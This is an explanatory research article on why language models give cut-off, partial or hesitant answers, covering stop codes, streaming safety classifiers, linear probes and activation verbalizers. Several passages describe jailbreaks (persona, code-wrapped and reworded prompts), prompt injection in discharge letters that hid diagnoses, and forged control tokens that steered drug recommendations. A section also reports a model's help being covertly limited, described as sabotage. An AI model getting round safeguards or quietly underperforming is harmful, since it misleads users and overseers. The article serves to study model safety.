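# What cut-off and hesitant answers reveal about the rules a language model has learned

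## What cut-off and hesitant answers are, and the claim under test

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes neither fully answer a request nor refuse it outright. Some answers break off in mid-sentence. Others give only part of what the user wanted, or open with an offer of help and then decline. According to the weak-enforcement reading, such answers occur because training has taught the model that the request is off limits, but the rule is too weak to stop the answer completely. If that is right, these answers are an easy way to find out what a model has learned. Otherwise, people who rely on the reading will find rules where there is only a length limit or a gap in knowledge.

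### How a model writes, stops and refuses

A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. At each step it takes in all the text so far, including the user's request, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software that runs the model picks one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the step. The vocabulary includes a special end-of-turn token, which the model uses to end its answer and which, like any other token, has some probability at every step. An answer stops either because the end-of-turn token was picked or because something outside the model halted the process.

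A stack of layers turns the input into these probabilities. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the channel that connects the layers, called the residual stream. It is a vector of numbers at each token position, hundreds long in small models and tens of thousands long in large ones. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. If a model marks a request as prohibited, the residual stream is an obvious place to look for the mark.

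There are several ways to pick the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, write the greedy answer *g* to a prompt *p* as

g_t = argmax_v P(v | p, g_<t)

which means that token number *t* is whichever token *v* has the highest probability given the prompt and the tokens already written. The answer ends at the first end-of-turn token or at a maximum length. The alternative is to draw the token at random according to the probabilities, and the temperature *T* controls how much chance enters. In effect, each probability is raised to the power 1/T, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Suppose a refusing first word has probability 0.8 and a helpful one 0.2 (invented numbers). At temperature 1 the odds are 4 to 1 for refusal. At temperature 2 they fall to 2 to 1, though nothing in the model has changed.

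Developers teach refusal by adjusting these probabilities. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes a process in which a model first learns to imitate responses that people wrote and then, in reinforcement learning, receives rewards for its own responses. Both stages reward text that looks like the output of a rule, without writing the rule into the model as a programmer would, so what the model learns from them is an empirical question.

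### Five kinds of output

Suppose a user asks how to open the padlock on a neighbour's garden shed without the key. Apart from a full answer and a plain refusal, the reply could take any of these forms (all the examples are invented):

- An abrupt stop. The reply explains what a padlock contains and ends with "Next, insert the".
- A comply-then-refuse answer, which opens as if helping and later explicitly declines. "Sure, you'll need two small tools. Actually, I can't help with opening a lock that isn't yours."
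- Partial compliance, which gives some of what the user asked for, or a general version of it, and withholds the rest. The reply describes how pins and springs hold a lock shut but includes no instructions for opening one.
- Deflection, which puts a neighbouring topic in place of the one the user raised. The reply suggests asking the neighbour for the key and compares the prices of local locksmiths.
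- Hedging. The reply does give a method, but wraps it in "this might possibly work", "it depends on the lock" and two warnings about the law.

Partial compliance has no sharp boundary, and researchers define it differently. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, limit the term to replies that seem cooperative but are deliberately vague and contain no refusal statement. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, count any reply that delivers a recognisable part of the task. They judge a reply by what it delivers, not what it announces, because models sometimes say they refuse and then answer, or say they will answer and then don't.

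Most of these types of output are uncommon in response to openly harmful requests. Li and colleagues put 200 such requests to 16 models and used another language model to classify the 3,200 replies. The models did not comply in 77% of cases, complied fully in 17%, and complied in part in only 4%; a safety filter blocked most of the remainder. Among the refusals, 90% were explicit, and the classifier found no softening hedges in any refusal. It looked for hedges only in refusals, so this result does not cover hedged help. Deflection is the exception, since 39% of the refusals came with substantive help on a safer alternative.

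Comply-then-refuse answers seem even rarer. Howard and colleagues built a detector that compares the opening of an answer with a list of known refusal openings. Such a detector should miss answers that start helpfully and refuse later, yet these made up only 4.3% of the refusals it missed. Most of the others opened with deflection, pushback or refusal wording that was not on the list.

### The weak-enforcement reading in four claims

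"The model has a rule but applies it weakly" bundles together several things that could be true or false separately. It is easier to test as four claims:

1. Representation: the model internally marks the request as prohibited.
2. Influence: this mark changes the output, for instance by making a refusal more probable.
3. Persistence: the mark is present even when the output ignores it.
4. Evidence: the visible text is a good sign that the mark is there.

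Probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's internal vectors, can test the claims about representation and persistence. To test the claim about influence, researchers have to change those vectors, for example along the refusal direction, a direction in the residual stream that separates refused from answered requests. To test the claim about evidence, they have to compare the model's internal state with its output across many answers with different causes.

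The evidence claim can fail even if the other three hold. A model might have many weakly enforced rules while nearly all the broken-off answers its users see come from a length limit. Those answers would then be poor evidence about the rules.

### Rules, reactions and habits

A rule links a condition to an action, such as withholding the answer if a request falls in a certain class. Two simpler things can produce the same text as such a rule.

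A model may refuse a request because the content looks harmful or because it is following something like a rule. These two causes lead to different responses when a request looks harmless but is prohibited, or looks harmful but is allowed. If a bank instructs its assistant never to discuss mortgage rates, only something like a rule would lead the assistant to decline a question about them, since nothing in the question is alarming. A programmer who asks how to kill a frozen process is using a violent word for a harmless task, so a model that refuses is probably reacting to the word.

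Real models respond to more than the wording of the question. Zheng and colleagues gave nine models neutral questions, such as a request for classic jokes, either alone or with a stated motive. The models often complied when the motive was benign (collecting jokes for a coffee-table book) and refused in various ways when it was malicious (finding jokes to offend people with). This does not establish that the models learned a rule, since the malicious motive is itself harmful-looking text and they may be reacting to that.

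The other simpler possibility is a habit of phrasing. Refusals tend to start alike. In tests by Qi and colleagues, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of 330 harmful instructions. They then forced the base version of the model, which had no safety training, to begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", and the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. A base model has learned from ordinary text that people who begin this way do not usually go on to help, so it can continue a refusal from those first words without having been trained to refuse.

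The wording of refusals can also change while models keep refusing. According to Li and colleagues, more than 90% of refusals by OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 included an apology, and by early 2026 the figure was between 0 and 4%. Yet none of the 16 models, old or new, complied with more than 38% of the requests. The reasons given also vary between models. Ethics was a stated reason in 92% of Claude Opus 4.6's refusals, whereas 92% of GPT-4o's included no reason. An apologetic or hesitant tone is therefore weak evidence about the rule a model has learned, since it may reflect little more than which company trained the model and when.

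### What it takes to represent a rule

In machine learning, "representation" often means any internal state, which would make the representation claim trivially true. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023), proposes a stricter standard. Under its three criteria, a part of a model represents a property of the input if the part carries information about the property, the model uses that information to perform its task, and the part could in principle misrepresent the property. Harding's examples concern grammar, but the criteria also apply to prohibition.

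Take a set of requests and label each one allowed or prohibited. Call the label Z, and let h be the vector in the residual stream at some fixed layer and position. The information criterion requires that knowing h reduce uncertainty about Z:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Here H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before looking at h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Researchers can use a probe to check whether h contains information about the label. The probe's average cross-entropy loss on requests it wasn't trained on is an upper limit on H(Z | h), so a low loss means the information is there. But as Harding points out, a successful probe shows only one way the information could be decoded. It doesn't show whether the model's later layers decode it.

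The use criterion addresses that. The experimenter alters h so that probes predict Z with less certainty, leaves information about other properties as intact as possible, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. In Harding's example, a model must continue "the man with the children" and gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If removing the information about singular and plural brings the two to 50% each, the model was using that information. If the model switches to "was" instead, the experimenter has disturbed something else. For prohibition, the output would be expected to shift from near-certain refusal towards an even chance of refusing or helping, not to garbled text.

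We can test for misrepresentation by correcting the information in h and checking whether the output improves. This may be the most useful of the three tests for the weak-enforcement reading, because it separates two failures that produce the same output. Suppose a model answers a request it should have refused. If h marked the request as allowed, the model misapplied its rule, and correcting h should restore the refusal. The failure is weak enforcement only if h already marked the request as prohibited and the later layers did not act on that information.

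Philosophers dispute parts of this scheme, and Harding herself offers the criteria as building blocks, not as necessary and sufficient conditions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to a particular task makes the resulting explanations less general, and that misrepresentation should not be a criterion because it explains nothing by itself. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds the misrepresentation criterion redundant for specifying when a model has beliefs. By contrast, *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) examines a small network that compares facial expressions, and suggests that misrepresenting two different inputs as the same helps explain why the network gives a wrong answer. Much of this dispute can be set aside here because the question concerns a single task, responding to requests.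 The loss of generality therefore matters little, and the correction test is informative whether or not it is part of the definition.

The use criterion poses a harder problem for the persistence claim, because it is unclear in what sense a model uses a mark that doesn't affect its output. *Use and usability* (2026), a review of how several disciplines employ the concept of representation, notes that information which never becomes available to the rest of a system has no role in producing behaviour, and may not deserve to be called a representation. Harding's test offers a possible answer because it applies to one input at a time, so a model can use the information on some requests and not on others. For a rule to be weakly enforced, the mark must appear on prohibited requests generally, produce refusals on some of them, and have no effect on the rest. A mark that never affects any output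 does not count as a weakly enforced rule.

Whether "waltzes" is a noun has a settled answer, but labelling something "prohibited" requires someone to choose a standard. If the labels come from the developer's written policy, a successful probe has found information about that policy. If they come from the model's own refusals, as they do for the internal classifier that Howard and colleagues trained, the probe predicts behaviour, which could come from a rule, a reaction or a habit.

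### Rival explanations and how to weigh them

Each of the five kinds of output can be explained without a weakly enforced rule. Software outside the model may have cut the answer short. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a page of developer documentation, lists separate codes for a natural ending, a length limit and a refusal, but someone who reads only the answer may never see them. Random sampling may have picked an improbable token that led to an unusual answer. The model's tendency to continue its own text fluently may have competed with its tendency to refuse. Developers may have trained the model to give general information and leave out the details, in which case a partial answer is what the rule intends. The model may also lack the information needed to finish.

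An output that fits the weak-enforcement reading may fit one of these rivals just as well or better. Bayes' rule makes the comparison exact:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(output | weakly enforced rule) / P(output | rival)

The prior odds compare how plausible the two explanations were before anyone saw the output. The fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of this output if the model has a weakly enforced rule, divided by its probability under the rival explanation. A ratio above 1 favours the weakly enforced rule, a ratio below 1 favours the rival, and a ratio near 1 means the output provides almost no evidence for either over the other.

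The partial answer about the padlock, which describes pins and springs and stops there, can lower the probability of a weakly enforced rule even though the weak-enforcement reading predicts such answers. In an example with invented numbers, an observer starts out thinking that deliberate training in partial help is twice as likely as a weakly enforced rule, so the prior odds of a weak rule are 1 to 2. A model with a weak rule would mostly refuse or mostly answer, and would produce a tidy partial answer like this one 10% of the time. A model trained in partial help would do so 30% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.30, or one third, so the posterior odds are 1 to 6. If these are the only two candidates, the probability of a weakly enforced rule drops from 33% to about 14%.

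The result depends on which explanation the weak rule is compared with. If the alternative is that the model knows nothing about opening locks, and such a model would give this answer only 5% of the time, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.05, so the same text doubles the odds in favour of a weak rule.

Repeating a request gives limited evidence about why the model answered as it did. Ten similar answers would justify multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio ten times only if they were independent given each explanation. They are not independent, because they come from the same model and request and so share whatever caused the first answer. After a few repetitions, the observer has mostly learned how often the model gives this answer. Varying the conditions reveals more about the cause, for instance by raising the length limit or asking a question that shows whether the model knows the missing details.

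## Cut-offs made by software around the model

Commercial assistants rarely send a model's text straight to the user. Other programs handle the text going into and out of the model, and they can block a request, pass it to a different model, halt an answer or cap its length. Most of these programs work without information about the model's internal state. When one of them cuts off an answer, the cut-off is poor evidence that the model has a weakly enforced rule.

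### The path of a deployed answer

When a user uploads a long file to a chat app and asks for a summary, an input filter may check more than the user's own words before the model responds. On Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, the checks also cover memory, files and web search results, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Something in the file can therefore trigger a block that the question alone would not. If the filter blocks the request, the model may write nothing. Google's API, the interface through which other software calls its models, has a separate field for the reason for such a block, according to Google Cloud's *GenerateContentResponse*.

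If the request passes, the model starts writing, and an output filter scores the text as it appears. Other software ends the answer if it reaches a length limit. The interface, an app or web page, then displays the result. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises developers to discard any partial text once a filter has stopped an answer. The same stop can therefore look like silence in an app that follows this advice and like hesitation in one that leaves half a sentence on the screen.

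### How a streaming classifier halts an answer

Chat services usually show an answer's words as the model produces them, so a filter that waited for the complete text would act too late. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that Anthropic built to judge unfinished answers. The researchers started from a constitution, a set of plain-language rules that sorts content into permitted categories, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and restricted ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model wrote example requests and answers for these categories, and the researchers used them to train one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output.

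The output classifier is itself a language model, with an added component that estimates at each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. Let t_1:T be an answer of T tokens, and let y be 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. Training minimises

L(y, t_1:T) = λ · L_NTP(t_1:T) + Σ_{T'=1}^{T} L_BCE(y, p(y = 1 | t_1:T'))

The sum runs over every beginning of the answer, from the first token alone to the full text. For each beginning, the binary cross-entropy L_BCE is large if the classifier's estimate is far from the correct label for the full answer. L_NTP, the ordinary loss for predicting the next token, acts as a stabiliser with weight λ.

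In training, each beginning of an answer is given the label of the whole answer, so the classifier learns to predict from the beginning whether the whole will be objectionable. It can stop the text before the first objectionable word, so the remaining fragment may look harmless.

The software halts the answer as soon as the classifier's score passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the scores after three successive words are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.65. The answer ends at the third word, even if a fourth would have lowered the score to 0.30. Because the software cannot undo a stop, Sharma and colleagues also tried training the classifier on its highest score so far instead of its current one, which improved performance.

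The classifier strictly enforces its own rule here, and the user would see the same broken sentence even if the model it guards had learned no such rule. When the classifier is right, the model was complying with the request. The model may have failed to enforce a rule of its own, but the evidence for that would be the text before the stop and the model's internal state, not the stop itself.

The latest version of the system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), complicates this picture because part of its filter is a probe on the guarded model's own internal vectors. According to Anthropic, the probe takes little compute, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to a summary by United Nations University, and the final decision gives its score a weight of 55% and the second classifier's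 45%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), by Google researchers, describes a similar cascade, with a probe followed by a language model that needs more compute.

When a filter of this kind stops an answer, that is some evidence that the model's vectors contained information about harm, which is Harding's first criterion for a representation. As with any probe result, it doesn't show whether the model used that information.

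Filters stop harmless answers too. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised the refusal rate on real Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points. For the newer system, United Nations University gives a false-positive rate of 0.05%, or one exchange in 2,000. Developers partly choose such rates when they set the threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares classifiers after adjusting each one to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Even at a rate of 0.05%, a service that handled ten million harmless exchanges a day (an invented figure) would mistakenly stop 5,000 of them.

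### When a different model finishes the answer

A blocked request can go to another model instead of leaving the user without an answer. Fable 5 launched with checks for offensive cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It also had an option to send blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) calls these safeguards "deliberately conservative" and acknowledges that benign technical work sometimes triggers them, so we can't assume that they have the low false-positive rates of the earlier classifiers. Anthropic still tells users to expect high fallback rates in cybersecurity. Flagged biology and chemistry requests now go to the newer Opus 5.

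When Claude Fable 5 launched, Anthropic covertly limited its help with requests about building frontier language models. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the system card, the document that accompanies a new model, on "new interventions that limit Claude's effectiveness" for such requests. Anthropic soon abandoned the policy after researchers accused it of "secret sabotage", as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. The company apologised, saying "We made the wrong trade-off" (WinBuzzer, 2026). While the policy was in force, a half-hearted answer about training infrastructure could have resulted from the developer's deliberate intervention, though to the user it would have looked like reluctance on the model's part.

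The switch can also happen in the middle of an answer. If the application streams its text and has fallback turned on, the second model receives what the first has written and continues from there, according to Anthropic. A change of tone halfway through may therefore mean that a different model took over. If the second model then declines, the result looks like a comply-then-refuse answer, though neither model reversed its decision. Without streaming, the API discards the first model's partial text and the second model starts over.

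Once a conversation has fallen back to a second model, the API may send later requests straight to that model for about an hour. Those answers contain no marker of a switch, because no model declined that turn, but the usage record still shows which model ran. Anthropic's own apps notify the user and show a label with the name of the model that answered. In apps that other companies build on the API, users depend on those companies to tell them.

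### Length limits, in products and in experiments

Developers can cap the number of tokens in an answer. Anthropic gives the example of a request to explain quantum physics in at most ten tokens, where the answer is bound to end mid-thought. A cap can also produce a blank reply, because reasoning models write a reasoning trace before the final answer and the trace counts towards the limit. *Responses API* (2026), a programmer's post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes models that used their whole allowance on reasoning and returned no visible message. If the question was sensitive, a user could easily mistake the blank reply for a refusal.

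Experimenters also create cut-offs when they limit the length of answers. If the limit is 128 tokens, or roughly 100 English words, an answer that would have given complete instructions may look like partial compliance. If the model would have started to comply and then refused at token 150, the refusal never appears and the answer is recorded as simple compliance.

If software caps answers at 128 tokens, a model that is still writing at that point is cut off whether it has a weakly enforced rule or no rule at all. The break therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence for either explanation.

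### Stop codes

The API normally returns the text with a code that shows why the answer ended. The table lists the main codes for text answers in the current documentation. The OpenAI codes come from *Chat*, the company's reference for its Chat Completions interface.

| Why the answer ended | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural end | end_turn | stop | STOP |
| Length limit | max_tokens, model_context_window_exceeded | length | MAX_TOKENS |
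| Safety stop | refusal | content_filter | SAFETY, PROHIBITED_CONTENT, BLOCKLIST |
| Copyright stop | no stop code; failed validation gives a 400 error | no separate code | RECITATION |

Google generally describes its copyright code as recitation from a source, and Google Cloud's *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)* describes it as potential copyright violations. OpenAI's *Get a model response* documents the company's other main interface, which labels an unfinished answer "incomplete" and gives a reason such as max_output_tokens or content_filter. The interface also has error codes for requests that fail altogether, such as bio_policy.

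The codes are better evidence than the text, but they can be ambiguous or wrong. OpenAI and Google use the natural-end code even when the model has hit a stop sequence, a string the developer chose to end answers. An answer that happens to contain the string is cut off there but gets the same code as a finished one. Anthropic has a separate code for stop sequences. In *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a developer reports that the API marked a GPT-5 answer "completed" although the length limit had cut it off. Cloud hosts may also add their own filters and codes, such as guardrail_intervened in AWS's *MessageStopEvent*.

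Anthropic's documents also disagree about what the code "refusal" covers. In the June launch guide, Bricken and colleagues write that both filter blocks and the model's own refusals return it. Anthropic's more recent *Handle streaming refusals* reserves the code for filters and lists the model's own refusals as ordinary text. The newer account is probably more reliable. If a named category such as "cyber" appears with the code, a filter stopped the answer, because the category identifies the classifier that intervened.

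An ordinary chat user can't see the code, the token limit or the filter's score. Researchers who use an API can see more. For a study of refusals published in August 2026, Li and colleagues reached the models they tested through OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models. In 2% of cases, an error showed that a safety filter had blocked the request. They sensibly left these cases out of their analysis of how models refuse, because no model had written the reply, but they could do this only because they saw the error. There were about half as many blocked requests as partially compliant answers, so counting them as the models' own behaviour would have considerably distorted the findings on unusual outputs.

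### Finding out what stopped an answer

Four checks can narrow down the cause of an abrupt stop. They are in order of effort, and the first is often enough.

1. Check the stop code. A safety code points to a filter, and a length code to a cap. A natural-end code suggests that the model chose to stop, once the developer has ruled out a stop sequence. If the service can switch models, the usage record shows which of them wrote the answer.
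2. Raise the length limit and send the request again. If the answer now runs past the old break and finishes, the cap was the cause. With a reasoning model, the new limit has to leave room for the reasoning trace as well as the answer.
3. Repeat the request several times, each time in a new conversation, because an earlier block can affect later turns. Stops at the same token count suggest a cap, even if the wording differs. Stops at the same point in the subject matter suggest a filter or the model itself. A stop that never recurs may have come from a dropped connection or an unusual random choice of token.
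4. Where possible, run the model from open weights without filters. Weights are the numbers that training has set inside a model, and some developers, including Meta and Alibaba's Qwen team, publish them. On their own computers, researchers control the length limit and can see whether the model picked the end-of-turn token. If the stop disappears under otherwise identical settings, the software around the hosted version was probably responsible.

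If the stop remains in the last check, the researchers can also examine the model's internal vectors to see whether a rule contributed to it. Outsiders cannot do this with Claude because its weights are private, and testing an open model instead would only show how that model behaves.

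## What a model registers about a request before it answers

Researchers who run an open model can examine its internal vectors before it starts to answer. These vectors can carry information about whether the request is harmful and whether the model is going to refuse it, and both bear on the weak-enforcement reading. If the vectors marked a request as harmful and the model answered anyway, that would fit the reading well. Studies have found only a few such cases, and it is not always clear what their methods measure.

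### How a linear probe works

The usual instrument is a linear probe. Building one takes four steps:

1. Choose a layer and a token position, run many prompts through the model, and record the residual-stream vector h for each prompt.
2. Give each prompt a label, for instance 1 if the model refused it and 0 if it answered.
3. Fit a formula that turns the vector into a score between 0 and 1: s = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Fitting adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the scores come as close as possible to the labels.
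4. Score new prompts that played no part in the fitting.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, points out that a probe's score depends only on how far h lies along w, which is one direction out of thousands. Moving h at right angles to w doesn't change the score.

The fourth step matters because the vectors are so long. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, each has 3,584 numbers. With only 1,000 training prompts, some w will almost always sort them perfectly, even if the labels came from coin flips, so only testing on new prompts can show whether the probe has found a real pattern.

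AUROC measures how well the scores rank those new prompts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen answered one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two refused prompts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two answered prompts score 0.6 and 0.1. The refused prompt scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Because AUROC depends only on the ranking, a probe with a high AUROC can still make many mistakes if its cut-off between the two classes is in the wrong place.

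### Predicting a refusal from the end of the prompt

Howard and colleagues' internal classifier is a probe of this kind. It reads the last token of the prompt, which is part of the formatting between the user's words and the answer. For each of seven open models, they trained the probe on 1,000 prompts, labelled by whether the model refused under greedy decoding. On 500 other prompts, half of them harmful, the AUROC was between 0.992 and 0.996. They also used those 500 prompts to choose the layer, which probably inflates the figures a little.

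A probe that detected only harmfulness would also do well on this test, because models refuse mostly harmful prompts. As a rough check, the published counts for Llama-3.1-8B imply that it refused at most 199 of the 500 prompts. If it refused 199, all of them harmful, it answered 250 harmless prompts and 51 harmful ones. A perfect yes-or-no label for harm would rank the 250 harmless prompts below every refused prompt and tie the 51 harmful ones with the refused prompts. Ties count as half, so the AUROC would be (250 + 25.5)/301, or about 0.92. The actual probe reached 0.996 on this model, so it must detect more than a yes-or-no label, possibly the coming refusal or a finer grading of harm.

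Howard and colleagues also looked at where in the model the wording of a refusal first appears. They used the logit lens, which converts the vector at an intermediate layer to token probabilities as if it came from the final layer. In 17 refusals by Qwen2.5-7B, "sorry" was never the top prediction before layer 22 of 28. It was the top prediction in 14 of the refusals at layer 22 and in all 17 by layer 23.

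Howard and colleagues conclude that the refusal precedes its wording. This is true of token position but not of network depth. The logit lens read the vector that predicts the third token of the answer, after the model had written "I'm", whereas the probe read the end of the prompt. But the Qwen2.5-7B probe also worked best at layer 22, so the coming refusal could not be read at a much shallower layer than the word "sorry". They also note that the logit lens doesn't identify the point where the model decides to refuse.

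### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

To tell a harm signal from a refusal signal, researchers need prompts that produce one without the other. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. They compared these with the more usual cases, refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones, in models from the Llama and Qwen families.

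The researchers read the vectors at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the control tokens. They chose these positions because models refused far fewer harmful requests when the control tokens were missing, which suggested that something important happens at those tokens.

At the end of the instruction, the vectors grouped by whether the request was harmful, regardless of whether the model went on to refuse it. Vectors for accepted harmful requests lay closer to those for refused harmful requests, and vectors for refused harmless requests lay closer to those for accepted harmless requests. At the end of the prompt, the vectors grouped instead by whether the model refused.

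This grouping has another possible explanation, which *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* acknowledges. The vectors at the end of the prompt might still encode harmfulness, with the model simply misjudging the requests it handles wrongly. To rule this out, the researchers turned to steering, which means adding a direction to the model's vectors and observing how the output changes. They computed the harmfulness direction as the difference between two averages at the end of the instruction:

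v = mean(h for harmful requests) − mean(h for harmless requests)

Zhao and colleagues took the refusal direction from the end of the prompt. In Llama-2, they found that its cosine similarity with the harmfulness direction was only about 0.1, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. But steering along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone weren't enough to distinguish them.

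The researchers designed a test in which the harmfulness and refusal directions should have opposite effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

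The first of these results is the stronger evidence, because a direction that merely produced refusing words would not produce "Certainly". The second is harder to interpret, because "No" is itself a refusing word. With a request about making a bomb, the refusal direction also produced "No", although the right answer was "Certainly". The refusal direction may simply push the model towards "No", regardless of whether the model represents the request as harmful.

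Later work supports the separation between the harm and refusal directions in some models but not all. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found a cosine of 0.16 between them in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. In its repeat of the question test, steering along the harm direction flipped only 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, a study of a multilingual model, found that the change in the vectors that accompanies refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer. By contrast, *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the two directions were closely aligned wherever both could be estimated.

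Studies may disagree partly because they examine different layers. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced both directions through Llama-3.1-8B and found them most similar around layer 12 and least similar in layers 20 to 28. A study of the middle layers could therefore find one signal where a study of later layers finds two.

If a model's harm and refusal signals are separate, it can answer a harmful request for different reasons. Chua and colleagues compared three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts that trick a model into answering requests it would normally refuse. Prompts that gave the model an unrestricted persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place, which fits a weakly enforced rule. Prompts that hid the request in computer code suppressed both signals. This looks more like a rule that the model failed to apply because nothing marked the request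 as harmful.

A third type of jailbreak, which rewords the request, suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal signal active, and the model still answered. A refusal signal at the end of the prompt therefore does not guarantee a refusal.

Chua and colleagues also measured harm signals over the first 32 tokens of the answer. The signals returned strongly for the persona and rewording attacks and moderately for the code attack, which could help explain why some answers start to comply and then stop. But by then the model's input included its own harmful text, so the later signals don't show that it had detected harm in the original request.

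Models also answer some harmful requests without a detectable harm signal. Zhao and colleagues built a detector from these signals and tested it on harmful requests that had used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals. It recognised 75% of them as harmful, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier. The detector found no harm signal in the other quarter, so the test gives no evidence that Qwen2 registered those requests as harmful before answering.

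### A medical model's concerns in words

A probe detects only the property labeled in its training data, while a natural-language autoencoder describes a vector in ordinary English. The autoencoder consists of two language models, which *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls the verbalizer and the reconstructor. The verbalizer receives a vector h and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor receives only this description and produces a vector ĥ, an estimate of h.

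After some initial training on examples, the two learn together. The verbalizer receives a higher reward the closer the rebuilt vector comes to the original:

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is sampled text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a penalty that keeps the verbalizer's style close to that of the initial examples. The reward requires only that the description let the reconstructor rebuild the vector, not that it be true.

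In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) used a publicly released verbalizer to study how Google's Gemma-3-27B handles unsafe medical requests. They gave the model 20 benign clinical questions and 20 unsafe requests, such as to fabricate trial data or withhold information from patients. The model refused 14 of the unsafe requests and complied with 6.

The verbalizer described the vector at layer 41 of 62 for every token of the request and the answer. Another language model then classified each description, and the words of the answer, as neutral, expressing a safety concern or containing an explicit refusal. This model received only the text to classify, not the request.

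While the model was reading, safety concerns appeared in the descriptions for 11 of the 14 unsafe requests it later refused, all 6 that it answered, and none of the 20 benign questions. The concerns therefore distinguished unsafe requests from benign ones but did not predict which requests the model would refuse. Explicit refusal appeared during reading for only 5 of the 14 refused requests. Once the model was writing, it appeared for all 14 and for none of the 6 answered ones. Hauke and colleagues conclude that the model commits to refusing only as it generates the answer.

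The six answered requests are the most direct evidence here for the persistence claim, that a mark can be present even when the output doesn't reflect it. The mark appeared in all six, but with so few requests the true rate could be as low as about 54%, the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. All the requests came from one benchmark and were openly unsafe, so it is unknown how often the mark would appear with subtler requests.

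The descriptions may also contain the verbalizer's knowledge instead of the model's. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses one version of this problem, text inversion, in which the verbalizer reproduces the text around the token without revealing how the model has interpreted it. A paraphrase of a request to fabricate trial data would sound alarming to the judge, but a paraphrase of an ordinary clinical question would not, so the 20 benign questions can't rule out text inversion. Harmless questions that contain alarming words would be a better control.

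Some evidence suggests that verbalizers do more than paraphrase. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens* tested models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The verbalizer's descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of token positions, but the word may have been guessable from the hints. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a control for this problem. One of its tests checks whether the descriptions reveal the native language of an essay's writer. The researchers also ask the original model to infer the language from the essay itself, using 32 phrasings of the question, to measure how much the text alone reveals.

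Verbalizers can also miss things. In a second experiment, Hauke and colleagues added hidden instructions to 50 hospital discharge letters, telling the model to leave diagnoses out of its summaries. The judge detected the manipulation in 49 cases from the descriptions but only 2 from the answers, which read like normal summaries. When forged control tokens were used to make the model favour certain drugs, it recommended one of them in all 50 cases, yet the judge flagged only 7 from the descriptions and none from the answers. A refusal signal may therefore be in the vector even if the description does not mention it.

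### When the refusal is settled

Using probes, Howard and colleagues could predict almost every refusal before the answer began, while in their medical study, Hauke and colleagues saw most refusals appear only during writing. These results seem to contradict each other, but the two studies differ in nearly every respect that could affect them.

| | Howard and colleagues | Hauke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
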